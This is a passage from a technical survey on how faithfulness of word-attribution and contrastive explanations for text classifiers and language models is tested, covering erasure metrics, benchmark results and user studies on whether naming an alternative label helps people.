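Nobody has a list of the words that a trained classifier really used, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. The most common approach, erasure, is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues set out the two standard versions in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations. Let p(x) be the predicted label's probability for the text x, and let r be the set of top-ranked words. Then

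comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words behind a prediction should sharply lower its probability. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should give nearly the same probability as the full text. In the three-label example, the dentist probability is 0.95 for "dental surgery", 0.84 for "dental" alone and 0.12 for "surgery" alone. An explanation that ranks "dental" first therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.83 and a sufficiency of 0.11. Ranking "surgery" first swaps the two values.

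The two tests can conflict when words duplicate each other. In the earlier review with "superb", "excellent" and "pleasant", either of the first two words was enough to add a full point to the positive logit, and "pleasant" added 0.2. With the logit in place of the probability, the results for the top-ranked word are:

| Top-ranked word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0.2 |
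| pleasant | 0.2 | 1.0 |

"Pleasant" does better on comprehensiveness and "superb" on sufficiency. If the explanation can include two words, "superb" and "excellent" together have a comprehensiveness of 1.0, so the result also depends on how many words the evaluator deletes. Evaluators often repeat the test with different numbers of words and average the results.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, repeat Ju and colleagues' 2021 objection that erasure tests mostly measure how closely an explanation method resembles the test. A method that scores each word by deleting it will always rank first on one-word comprehensiveness, because it computes the same quantity.

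### Missing words or a broken text?

Deletion also produces texts unlike any in the classifier's training data. If a tester cuts a 40-word review to eight scattered words, the classifier's confidence may drop because the text is fragmented, regardless of which words are missing.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, deal with this by comparing each explanation with random ones. They keep only the top 20% of tokens and compute how much of the score s survives:

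share kept = (s(r alone) − s(empty text)) ÷ (s(x) − s(empty text))

In their illustration, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone get 0.72, and an empty text gets 0.50. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the full text's 0.28 increase over the empty text, a share of 0.79. They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of two tokens. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Keeping only random tokens also breaks up the text, so the comparison removes most of the effect of that damage. Some of the effect may remain, because an explanation that picks neighbouring words leaves a readable phrase, which random tokens rarely do.

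As a second safeguard, they replace the other words with passages from other texts instead of deleting them, leaving out words that give away a label. When they used attention weights to explain Llama 3.2, a small language model, on e-SNLI (the version of SNLI with human-marked words), the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. On IMDB, replacement raised the win rate from 71% to 92%, perhaps because deletion does more damage to long reviews. For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the two methods gave almost the same win rate, 77.3% and 77.5%, and this agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than either figure alone.

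Basu and Chakraborty tested integrated gradients only on BERT. Their sufficiency score is higher when the top words preserve more of the prediction, so higher is better here.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Integrated gradients came second on the two datasets of short texts and last on IMDB. On two question-answering datasets, no method scored above about 0.10. These figures hardly support Basu and Chakraborty's claim that integrated gradients "shows strong results on encoder models", the family BERT belongs to.

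The study also reports the share of texts on which each method beat random words by a statistically significant margin. For integrated gradients, this was 0% on all five datasets. However, the method could have beaten every random set on 49 of the 500 texts and still scored 0%. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. The correction for testing 500 texts at once accepts k texts only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.1 ÷ 500. Since no p-value can be below 1/101, k must be at least 50. The correction would also explain why every nonzero rate in the study's BERT results is above 10%.

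Explanations that matched human judgement more closely did not tend to have higher win rates. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared the win rate with the overlap between the explanation and the words people had marked, and the correlation stayed between −0.04 and 0.04 for three language models.

### Texts with a built-in answer

Testers can also avoid the problem of broken texts by building texts in which they know where the evidence is. Bastings and colleagues did this by planting single tokens as shortcuts. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) does it with whole sentences. It joins sentences with different labels into a mosaic, half from a target label and half from other labels, and uses each method to explain the target label. Positive scores should fall in the target label's sentences and negative scores in the others.

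The TextFocus score is the share of the attribution that has the right sign for its sentence, after dividing each score by the length of its sentence. Suppose the target is negative and the mosaic contains "dull plot" and "great cast". If a method gives "dull" 0.6, "plot" 0.1, "great" −0.5 and "cast" 0.2, only the score for "cast" has the wrong sign. The TextFocus score is therefore (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 1.4, or 0.86. Random attributions would average 0.5.

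Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDB and Emotion, a dataset of tweets with six labels.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| The other four | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

When Mariotti and colleagues gave the SST-2 classifier random weights, the score of integrated gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the result depends on what the model learned. Plain gradients scored low because the researchers averaged the gradient over all the numbers in a token's embedding, and the sign of that average doesn't show whether the token counts for or against the label. Gradient SHAP's low score is more surprising, since the method averages gradients along much the same path as integrated gradients. It also adds random noise to the input, which may have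 lowered its score.

A mosaic also differs from ordinary text, because few reviews contain two strongly positive sentences and two strongly negative ones in random order. The built-in answer can be wrong too. A review with a positive label may contain a complaint, and a faithful attribution that marks the complaint as negative then loses points. Mariotti and colleagues reduce this risk by using only sentences that the classifier labels correctly.

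Integrated gradients was nearly the best method on IMDB in TextFocus and the worst in ICE. One likely reason is that TextFocus ignores where in a sentence the credit falls, so a method that credits the full stop after "dull plot" does as well as one that credits "dull". ICE counts only the top fifth of the tokens, so a full stop among them displaces a more informative word. The punctuation that Kamp and colleagues found among the top tokens of integrated gradients would therefore lower its score in ICE but not in TextFocus. Integrated gradients also had favourable settings in TextFocus. Mariotti and colleagues increased the number of steps until the attributions summed to within 1% of the correct total, and they used the baseline that had done best on the same test.

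### Texts that fool the classifier

Manna and Sett proposed a test that deletes nothing. They search for a small change to a text, such as a synonym or a typo, that makes the classifier switch labels. Since the prediction has changed, they argue, the model's reasoning must have changed too, and a faithful explanation should look different. They call the size of the difference adversarial sensitivity:

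sensitivity = 1 − (τ + 1) ÷ 2

Here τ is a version of Kendall's tau for rankings that may contain different tokens. The result is 0 if the two explanations rank the words identically, 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are reversed. The table gives results for DistilBERT when the change was a word swap, with comprehensiveness for comparison.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | Sensitivity, SST-2 | Sensitivity, AG News |
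|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Judging by the names, the version multiplied by the input is closer to the full integrated gradients formula, and the one labelled "integrated gradients" is the average gradient alone. If so, the full method did about as well as LIME and SHAP on this test, but less well on comprehensiveness.

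The test has a flaw that Manna and Sett do not discuss. They always explain the predicted label, so when the prediction changes, the score being explained changes too. If there are two labels and their logits are nearly opposite, every word that counted for the old label counts against the new one. A signed attribution then reverses its ranking even if the classifier weighs the words almost exactly as before, while an unsigned score, such as the size of the gradient, keeps its ranking. This would explain why plain gradients scored so low, and why most methods scored lower on AG News, where a switch between two of four labels doesn't reverse the whole ranking. Explaining the same label for both texts would remove the effect.

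### An explanation that has already sat the test

Han and colleagues used deletion to test Contrast-CAT, which compares a text with reference texts that score very low on the predicted label. They removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens and averaged the drop in the label's probability. On BERT, the results for Contrast-CAT and its two closest rivals were as follows (higher is better):

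| Method | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |
| TIS, which masks groups of tokens | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| AttCAT, which uses no reference texts | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |

Contrast-CAT also led on AG News and when they removed the most important tokens from DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

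Much of this lead comes from a filtering step. For each text, Contrast-CAT computes about 30 attributions, one per reference text. It then deletes each attribution's top tokens one at a time, measures how far the probability drops, and keeps only the attributions with unusually large drops. The evaluation measures nearly the same thing. Without the filter, Contrast-CAT's average over the four datasets falls from 0.696 to 0.556, compared with 0.534 for TIS. TIS would probably score higher too if it could produce 30 explanations and keep the ones that did best under deletion.

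Integrated gradients was not among the methods compared, and other studies delete different shares of the text from different models. The published scores therefore do not show whether integrated gradients or contrastive explanations are more faithful.

### Language models that write their answers

For language models that classify a text by generating the label, the evidence for gradient methods is mixed. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven such models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets. With deletion, gradient attributions had a win rate below 50% in half of the 28 model-dataset pairs. Basu and Chakraborty call such results "anti-faithful", though some, such as 49.6%, are indistinguishable from chance. At the other extreme, the win rate was 97% for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI. Basu and Chakraborty did not test integrated gradients on the larger models because it needed too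 much memory.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. On e-SNLI, the win rate of gradients for GPT-2 was 15% with one wording and 69% with another. But with either wording, GPT-2 gave the right label only about a third of the time, which is what guessing among three labels would achieve.

Huang and Chan (2026) included integrated gradients in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They removed tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the predicted label changed. They also ran the test in reverse, adding the most important tokens first and recording how often the label was still wrong. The table shows averages over IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

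| Test | Integrated gradients, Llama 3.1 8B | Random, Llama 3.1 8B | Integrated gradients, Mistral 7B | Random, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (higher is better) | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.252 | 0.238 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.224 |

Integrated gradients was barely better than random at finding words whose removal changes the label, and on IMDb it was worse than random for both models. But it was clearly better than random at finding words that restore the label. Repeated evidence in the text could explain the difference. A long review may express the same opinion ten times, so a few of the right words are enough to restore the prediction, but deleting them leaves plenty of others that support the same label.

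The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern in a softer test, which sets each token's embedding to zero with a probability that depends on its attribution. Huang and Chan noticed that the original form of this test gave an advantage to methods that produce high attributions, because those methods kept more of the text. On IMDb reviews, random attributions kept 80 tokens on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled each method's attributions so that all methods kept the same expected number of tokens. On the three classification datasets, integrated gradients then averaged 0.65 in the sufficiency version, compared with 0.58 for random attributions. In the comprehensiveness version, both scored 0.33.

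Huang and Chan used only 16 integration steps to save memory and time. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended at least 20 for much smaller networks, so part of the weak result may come from a poor approximation of the integral.

### Matching the test to the question

These erasure tests all measure what happens to the predicted label, which suits an explanation of why the model chose that label but not a contrastive explanation. For example, suppose a classifier has the labels dentist, surgeon and poet, and the text is "dental clinic". "Clinic" adds 2 to both the dentist and surgeon logits, "dental" adds 1 to the dentist logit, and the poet logit is always 1.5.

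| Text | Dentist logit | Surgeon logit | Poet logit | Dentist probability | Dentist minus surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dental clinic | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 1 |
| dental ("clinic" deleted) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| clinic ("dental" deleted) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0 |

Deleting "clinic" cuts the dentist probability almost in half and makes poet the most likely label, but it leaves dentist's logit margin over surgeon at 1. An ordinary attribution of the dentist logit gives "clinic" 2 and "dental" 1, while a contrastive attribution of that margin gives them 0 and 1. Both are exactly right, but a test that deletes each explanation's top word favors the ordinary attribution if it measures the drop in the dentist probability (0.30 against 0.25) and the contrastive one if it measures the drop in the margin (1 against 0).

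A contrastive explanation therefore needs its own version of the erasure tests:

contrastive comprehensiveness = margin(x) − margin(x without r)

contrastive sufficiency = margin(x) − margin(r alone)

The measure δ of Jacovi and colleagues resembles the first of these but shrinks when the model is already confident. The safeguards described above also apply here. A tester can compare the drop in the margin with the drop from removing random words, and can fill the gaps with passages from texts about neither label. A mosaic for testing a contrastive attribution should contain only sentences from the fact and the foil, such as one from a dentist's biography and one from a surgeon's, because evidence against dentist in a poet's biography would be irrelevant to the contrast between dentist and surgeon.

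Han and colleagues report a check that can rule out a method before any deletion. They explained two different labels for the same text and correlated the two rankings. For raw attention weights, the correlation was 1.00 on all four datasets because the weights don't depend on which label the analyst asks about, so subtracting the foil's explanation from the fact's would leave nothing.

Ordinary attributions should also be tested against the output they explain. Deleting a word can move a label's logit and its probability in opposite directions, as deleting "surgery" did in the first "dental surgery" table, so a correct attribution of the logit can score badly on a test that measures the probability.

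### What no complete and linear attribution can show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) proves a limit that better tests cannot remove. For some models, a person who uses an attribution to infer how the model would behave if the input changed slightly can do no better than guess. The result assumes that the attributions are complete and linear, as those of integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough that a function's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour further away, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

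A one-word example shows why. Let x be the position on a line through the embedding space, with the baseline at 0, the actual word at 1 and a near-synonym at 1.1. Model A's logit is 2x. Model B's logit rises as 4x, reaches 3 at x = 0.75, and then falls at the same rate.

| Model | Logit at baseline | Logit at the word | Attribution | Logit at the near-synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
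| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

By completeness, the attribution is 2 in both cases. The near-synonym raises the logit in A and lowers it in B, but anyone who sees only the attribution has to make the same prediction for both. If they predict a rise with probability q, they are right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These sum to 1, so on average they do no better than a coin toss. The theorem extends this to inputs with many features and to any rule for drawing conclusions from the attributions.

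When words interact, integrated gradients may not show how deleting a word affects the logit. In the review with "superb" and "excellent", deleting either word leaves the logit unchanged. A classifier that added 0.5 to the logit for each word would get the same attributions, but deleting either word would lower its logit by 0.5.

The same problem arises when the target score is the margin. The margin is also a function of the text, integrated gradients of it is still complete and linear, and the subtraction doesn't make the possible functions simpler. If the surgeon logit is always 0, the dentist logits of A and B are also their margins over surgeon, so the contrastive attribution is 2 in both. A reader can't tell from it whether the near-synonym would increase or decrease the margin.

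This worst-case result shows that such models exist, but it does not show that the classifiers people train behave like B. Bastings and colleagues found that some configurations of common methods recover planted tokens, so attributions can be informative in practice. But completeness and linearity, the properties that make integrated gradients attractive in theory, cannot guarantee that attributions will be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about the model, then running it on inputs that answer that question. For example, an analyst can learn what a near-synonym does by substituting it.

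### What an edit proves

Running the classifier on a text with a contrastive edit shows whether the edit changes the label, without any assumption about baselines, paths or linearity. This check works even if the edit is oddly worded, but such an edit may be a poor guide to how the classifier treats ordinary texts.

Evidence from a contrastive edit applies to the edit as a whole, not to each part. Suppose a biography has a margin of 3.5 for dentist over surgeon. The word "dental" contributes 2 to that margin, and "heart" would contribute −3. Replacing "dental" with "heart" takes the margin to −1.5 and changes the label. Deleting "dental" alone would leave the margin at 1.5, and adding "heart" alone would leave it at 0.5, so neither change is enough by itself. You can't tell this from the edited text without running the classifier two more times.

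The edit shows even less about the words it did not change, and it may work only because they are there. If changing "superb" to "dreadful" makes a review negative, "excellent" may have had no influence, or it may have raised the score but not enough to offset "dreadful". One edit also doesn't show how the classifier treats a word in general. To test that, an analyst could make the same replacement in a hundred other biographies that contain "dental" and count how often the label changes.

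## Does naming the alternative help people?

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being useful to the person reading it. Supporters of contrastive explanations claim that people ask contrastive questions, that they prefer contrastive answers, and that such answers help them predict a model's behaviour or make better decisions. Each claim needs separate evidence, because people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing or learn from one they dislike.

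Yin and Neubig ran the most direct test of whether people predict a model's output better when its explanation names an alternative (a foil). They explained next-word predictions by GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, rather than a classifier's labels, so their results are only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

### Sentences where grammar decides

Before involving any users, they checked whether contrastive scores point to the right words. They used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one grammatical and one not. They treated the grammatical word as the fact and the ungrammatical one as the foil. For each grammar rule, they specified which earlier word decides between the two, and software located that word in every sentence.

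| Rule | Text so far | Fact and foil | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pronoun matches the noun it refers to | Katherine can't help | herself, himself | Katherine |
| Some verbs need a living agent | Amanda was respected by some | waitresses, picture | respected |
| "This" and "these" match their noun | Phillip was lifting this | mouse, mice | this |
| "Ever" is allowed only in some contexts | Even these trucks have | often, ever | Even |
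| A verb matches its subject | A sketch of lights | doesn't, don't | sketch |

Three metrics measured how well an explanation matched the expected evidence. Suppose the tokens of "A sketch of lights" score 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5.

- The dot product is the total score of the evidence tokens, here 0.3.
- Probes needed is the number of wrong tokens a reader would check, going down the ranking, before reaching an evidence token. Here it is 1, because "lights" ranks above "sketch".
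- The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 ÷ (rank of the first evidence token) over many sentences. This sentence contributes 1/2, and a perfect method would score 1.

Contrastive explanations generally did better on all three. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over the 11 sets of sentence pairs for which the paper reports results.

| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, foil |
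|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random scores average 0.57 for both models, because guessing often finds the right word when so few precede the prediction. Most of the methods without a foil are barely better. With a foil on GPT-Neo, erasure is clearly better than random, but gradient times input is not.

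The test suits contrastive explanations by design, because the expected evidence is what distinguishes the fact from the foil. An ordinary explanation also has to explain why the next word is a noun or a verb, so it can score low without being wrong.

Yin and Neubig also report that for most methods the foil helped more when the evidence was further from the predicted word. They conclude that contrastive explanations better capture decisions that depend on distant context. However, the average distance in the 11 sets ranges only from one token to about four.

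Part of this pattern arises because ordinary gradient times input tends to credit the last word before the prediction. The method scores very well when that word is the evidence, as in "lifting this". On the set that includes this example, its score for GPT-2 was 0.98, and adding a foil lowered it to 0.51. When an adjective separated the evidence from the predicted word, as in "those lucky guys", the ordinary score was 0.35 and the foil raised it to 0.48.

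The pattern doesn't hold for every combination of method and model either. Across the 11 sets, distance correlates with the gain from the foil at about 0.84 for gradient times input on GPT-2, but at about −0.5 for erasure on GPT-Neo, the combination that gained most from a foil.

A next-word prediction has a huge number of possible foils, so a further experiment grouped foils whose explanations were alike. The researchers took frequent words as facts and contrasted each with 10,000 foils in 500 sentences from Wikipedia. One group for the fact "he" contained "she", "her" and "hers", and one for "man" contained "fruit", "ship" and "glass". In such cases a single foil can stand in for many similar ones. Other groups were less informative. For example, one group for "back" consisted mostly of very common words such as "the" and "to".

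### Guessing the model's word

In the user study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "herself" and "himself" or "wine" and "grape". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements. The explanation method was chosen at random for each pair and stayed the same for all 40 sentences. GPT-2 had given the correct word the higher probability in exactly half of the sentences, so students could not succeed by choosing the word that fitted best.

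| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy when GPT-2 was right | Accuracy when GPT-2 was wrong | Called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | not asked |
| Gradient times input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient times input with foil | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure with foil | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

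The foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 points with either method. Each row is based on 800 judgements, so the gain is 12 or 13 more correct answers. If the judgements were independent, the standard error of the combined gain would be about 1.7 points, and a gain of this size could easily be chance. Yin and Neubig instead fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. They estimated the effect at 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, which is at the usual threshold for significance.

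It is also unclear where the gain comes from. In the table, it is concentrated in sentences GPT-2 got wrong. In the fitted model, accuracy rises by 2.6 points where GPT-2 was right and falls slightly where it was wrong. Whichever is correct, students who saw a contrastive explanation of one of GPT-2's mistakes did little better than chance, which is weak support for using these explanations to reveal errors.

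Adding a foil changed the students' opinions much more than their accuracy. They called erasure useful 18 percentage points more often with a foil than without one, but for gradient times input the difference was less than 2 points.

The contrastive explanation could have given the answer away, because it explains why GPT-2 preferred one of the two words on the screen. If "Katherine" is marked as strong support for the chosen word, the student can work out that the word is "herself". In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had advised against showing some kinds of explanation during such a test because they can reveal the model's output. Yin and Neubig reply that scores on input words do not easily reveal the answer. They also wanted to know whether an explanation helps people predict the model's choice in the same sentence it explains.

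The accuracy of about 65% supports this reply, since it would have been close to 100% if the explanations simply gave away the answer. But a small leak would be enough to produce a gain of 1.5 points. The students saw the same word pair and the same method 40 times in a row, and the paper's sample screen shows whether their last answer was correct. They could have learned which pattern of colours goes with which word without learning how GPT-2 handles new sentences. A stricter test would show explanations during practice and remove them before the students make their final guesses.

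Every student, including those who got no explanation, saw both candidate words. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of computing scores against the alternative, not the benefit of naming it.

### Guessing the label from a few words

Integrated gradients, which that study did not include, ranked first in a different test with people. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, showed 400 crowdworkers only the highest-scoring words of a text, with dots in place of the rest. The workers had to choose the text's label or answer "I don't know". The texts were 100 film reviews from IMDB and 100 articles from AG News, all of which a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. Each version of a text had 5 to 40 visible words. Five workers judged each version, which counted as recognised if the true label got the most votes.

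The overall score is the percentage of texts recognised, with more weight on the harder versions that showed fewer words.

| Method | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Attention weights, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Plain gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Gradient times input | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 |

Random words did fairly well on AG News, presumably because almost any few words from a sports report suggest sport.

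The test measures whether a person can recognise the topic or sentiment from the top words, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The correct answer was the text's true label, so the workers did not have to predict the classifier's output. On texts that BERT had labelled correctly, its output and the true label are the same, so the test cannot distinguish between predicting one and predicting the other.

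Lu and colleagues repeated the test with another 400 workers and with texts that BERT had labelled wrongly, again counting the true label as the correct answer. Given five words from integrated gradients, workers labelled 50 of 100 news articles correctly but only 21 of 100 film reviews. The low figure for reviews is not necessarily bad, because words that show why BERT wrongly called a review positive should lead people to answer "positive" too.

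Workers sometimes did worse when they saw more words. With integrated gradients, they recognised 28 of the 100 film reviews from a shorter list of words but failed with a longer one. For one negative review, they succeeded with 5 and 10 words but failed with 20, 30 and 40. A longer list can include words that suit either label. Contrastive attributions are meant to leave these words out, but the study did not include any such attributions.

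### What people ask for and what they like

The claim that people ask contrastive questions rests mainly on work by Lipton and Miller on how people explain events to one another. Annotators in a study by Eberle and colleagues marked half as many words when the question named an alternative, but this shows how people respond to contrastive questions, not how often they ask them. Experiments on explanations of AI systems rarely show how often people ask them either, because the researchers usually write the questions.

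The evidence on which explanations people prefer is mixed. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) asked 698 people to imagine receiving a decision from an AI system, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Each participant read one scenario and ranked six explanations. One listed all the causes, while others compared the participant with someone who had got the opposite outcome, with their own past situation, or with a hypothetical version of themselves.

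The complete list ranked first overall for understanding, usefulness and trust. The exception was the refused loan, where participants preferred to hear what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from someone who got one. In a scenario about arriving late, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the complete list. When participants gave reasons for their rankings, 524 of them mentioned qualities such as "easy" or "clear", and only 77 mentioned the kind of comparison.

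The ranking does not isolate the effect of contrast, because the contrastive explanations were also shorter. People who preferred the complete list may have wanted more information without objecting to a comparison. The scenarios were fictional, so there was no actual model for participants to understand or misunderstand.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explanations for language software. The interviewees named faithfulness and simplicity as the main requirements, and 73% were not very satisfied with current methods. A foil can make an explanation simpler, but people in the loan study did not always find the simplicity worth the missing detail.

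A preferred explanation can also be too persuasive. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, a 2025 experiment on forecasts about business processes, compared explanations based on feature importance, rules and counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the forecast. Among people who had been led to see the AI as inaccurate, feature importance lowered the average agreement score, but counterfactuals raised it from 3.16 to 3.48, which is not necessarily an improvement if the AI is in fact inaccurate.

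### Do people decide better?

In the experiment closest to the text classification discussed here, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, first ran a pilot with 50 beer reviews, a simple linear classifier and 50 people in each group. One group saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. A second also saw the most influential words for the predicted label, and a third saw the words for both labels in different colours.

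Neither kind of highlighting changed accuracy significantly, though highlighting words for one label worked slightly better than highlighting words for both. Highlighting words for one label also made people more likely to accept the prediction, even when it was wrong, and highlighting words for both had less of this effect. One review began with a positive sentence but ended negatively, and a reader who saw only the positive highlights could easily have stopped at the first sentence.

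Because the classifier was linear and had two labels, the third group effectively saw a signed attribution of the margin, while the second group saw only the positive part. The pilot therefore suggests that showing the words that favour the foil can help, even if using a different target score would not change the ranking.

The main study had 1,626 participants and added book reviews and questions from a law school entrance test. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that the RoBERTa classifier used for the reviews was right 84% of the time. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence. People did better with explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

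*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for this. Its reanalysis estimates how much an explanation could improve decisions beyond what people already achieve. For the sentiment reviews, the possible improvement was close to zero for every kind of explanation, except for showing the words for a single label on book reviews. People can read a review themselves, so highlighting "awful" adds little. In another study, on spotting deceptive texts, explanations did reliably improve people's decisions.

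*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested a harder task, fact-checking, with 80 crowdworkers. Each worker judged 20 claims written to be difficult. Workers were right 59% of the time without help and 74% of the time with an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). When ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people without help on the same kind of claim.

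Another group saw two arguments from ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it. They relied significantly less on wrong explanations, but were no more accurate overall than people who read Wikipedia passages. It is hard to attribute the lower reliance to the contrast, because this group was not told which answer ChatGPT favoured and so had no verdict to follow. The arguments were also newly written text that did not show which words had influenced the model's own answer.

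The best evidence that naming the alternative helps people comes from a task without a text classifier. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. A simulated AI recommended an exercise and was right 71% of the time. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for the recommendation. A contrastive explanation named the exercise that most people would probably have chosen and covered only the differences between the two. One such difference might be that pilates does more for flexibility than resistance training does.

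Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI, then another five alone. Scores on the last five measured learning, and the table shows them adjusted for scores on the first five.

| Condition | Correct afterwards, without AI | Correct while using AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with people's likely choice | 47% | 56% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 57% |

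Explanations that contrasted the AI's recommendation with people's likely choice led to significantly more learning than ordinary explanations, although the difference was less than half a question out of five. They did not improve decisions made with the AI, and people followed wrong recommendations 58% of the time with either type of explanation. This may partly reflect the study's design, because when the AI was wrong, the alternative named in the explanation was an even worse choice. People would have had more reason to doubt the AI if the alternative had been the correct answer.

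Participants' sense of competence was unrelated to how much they learned. Contrastive explanations shown before a decision gave them a greater sense of choice than ordinary explanations did, but not a greater sense of competence. Participants who had to choose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less in control, but they learned about as much as those who saw the predicted foil.

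The foil in this experiment came from a model trained on earlier participants' answers to predict what people would choose. Participants were correct 47% of the time afterwards with the predicted foil and 41% with a random one, but the difference was not quite significant. For a text classifier, the equivalent foil would be the label readers are most likely to expect, which is not always the classifier's second-ranked label.
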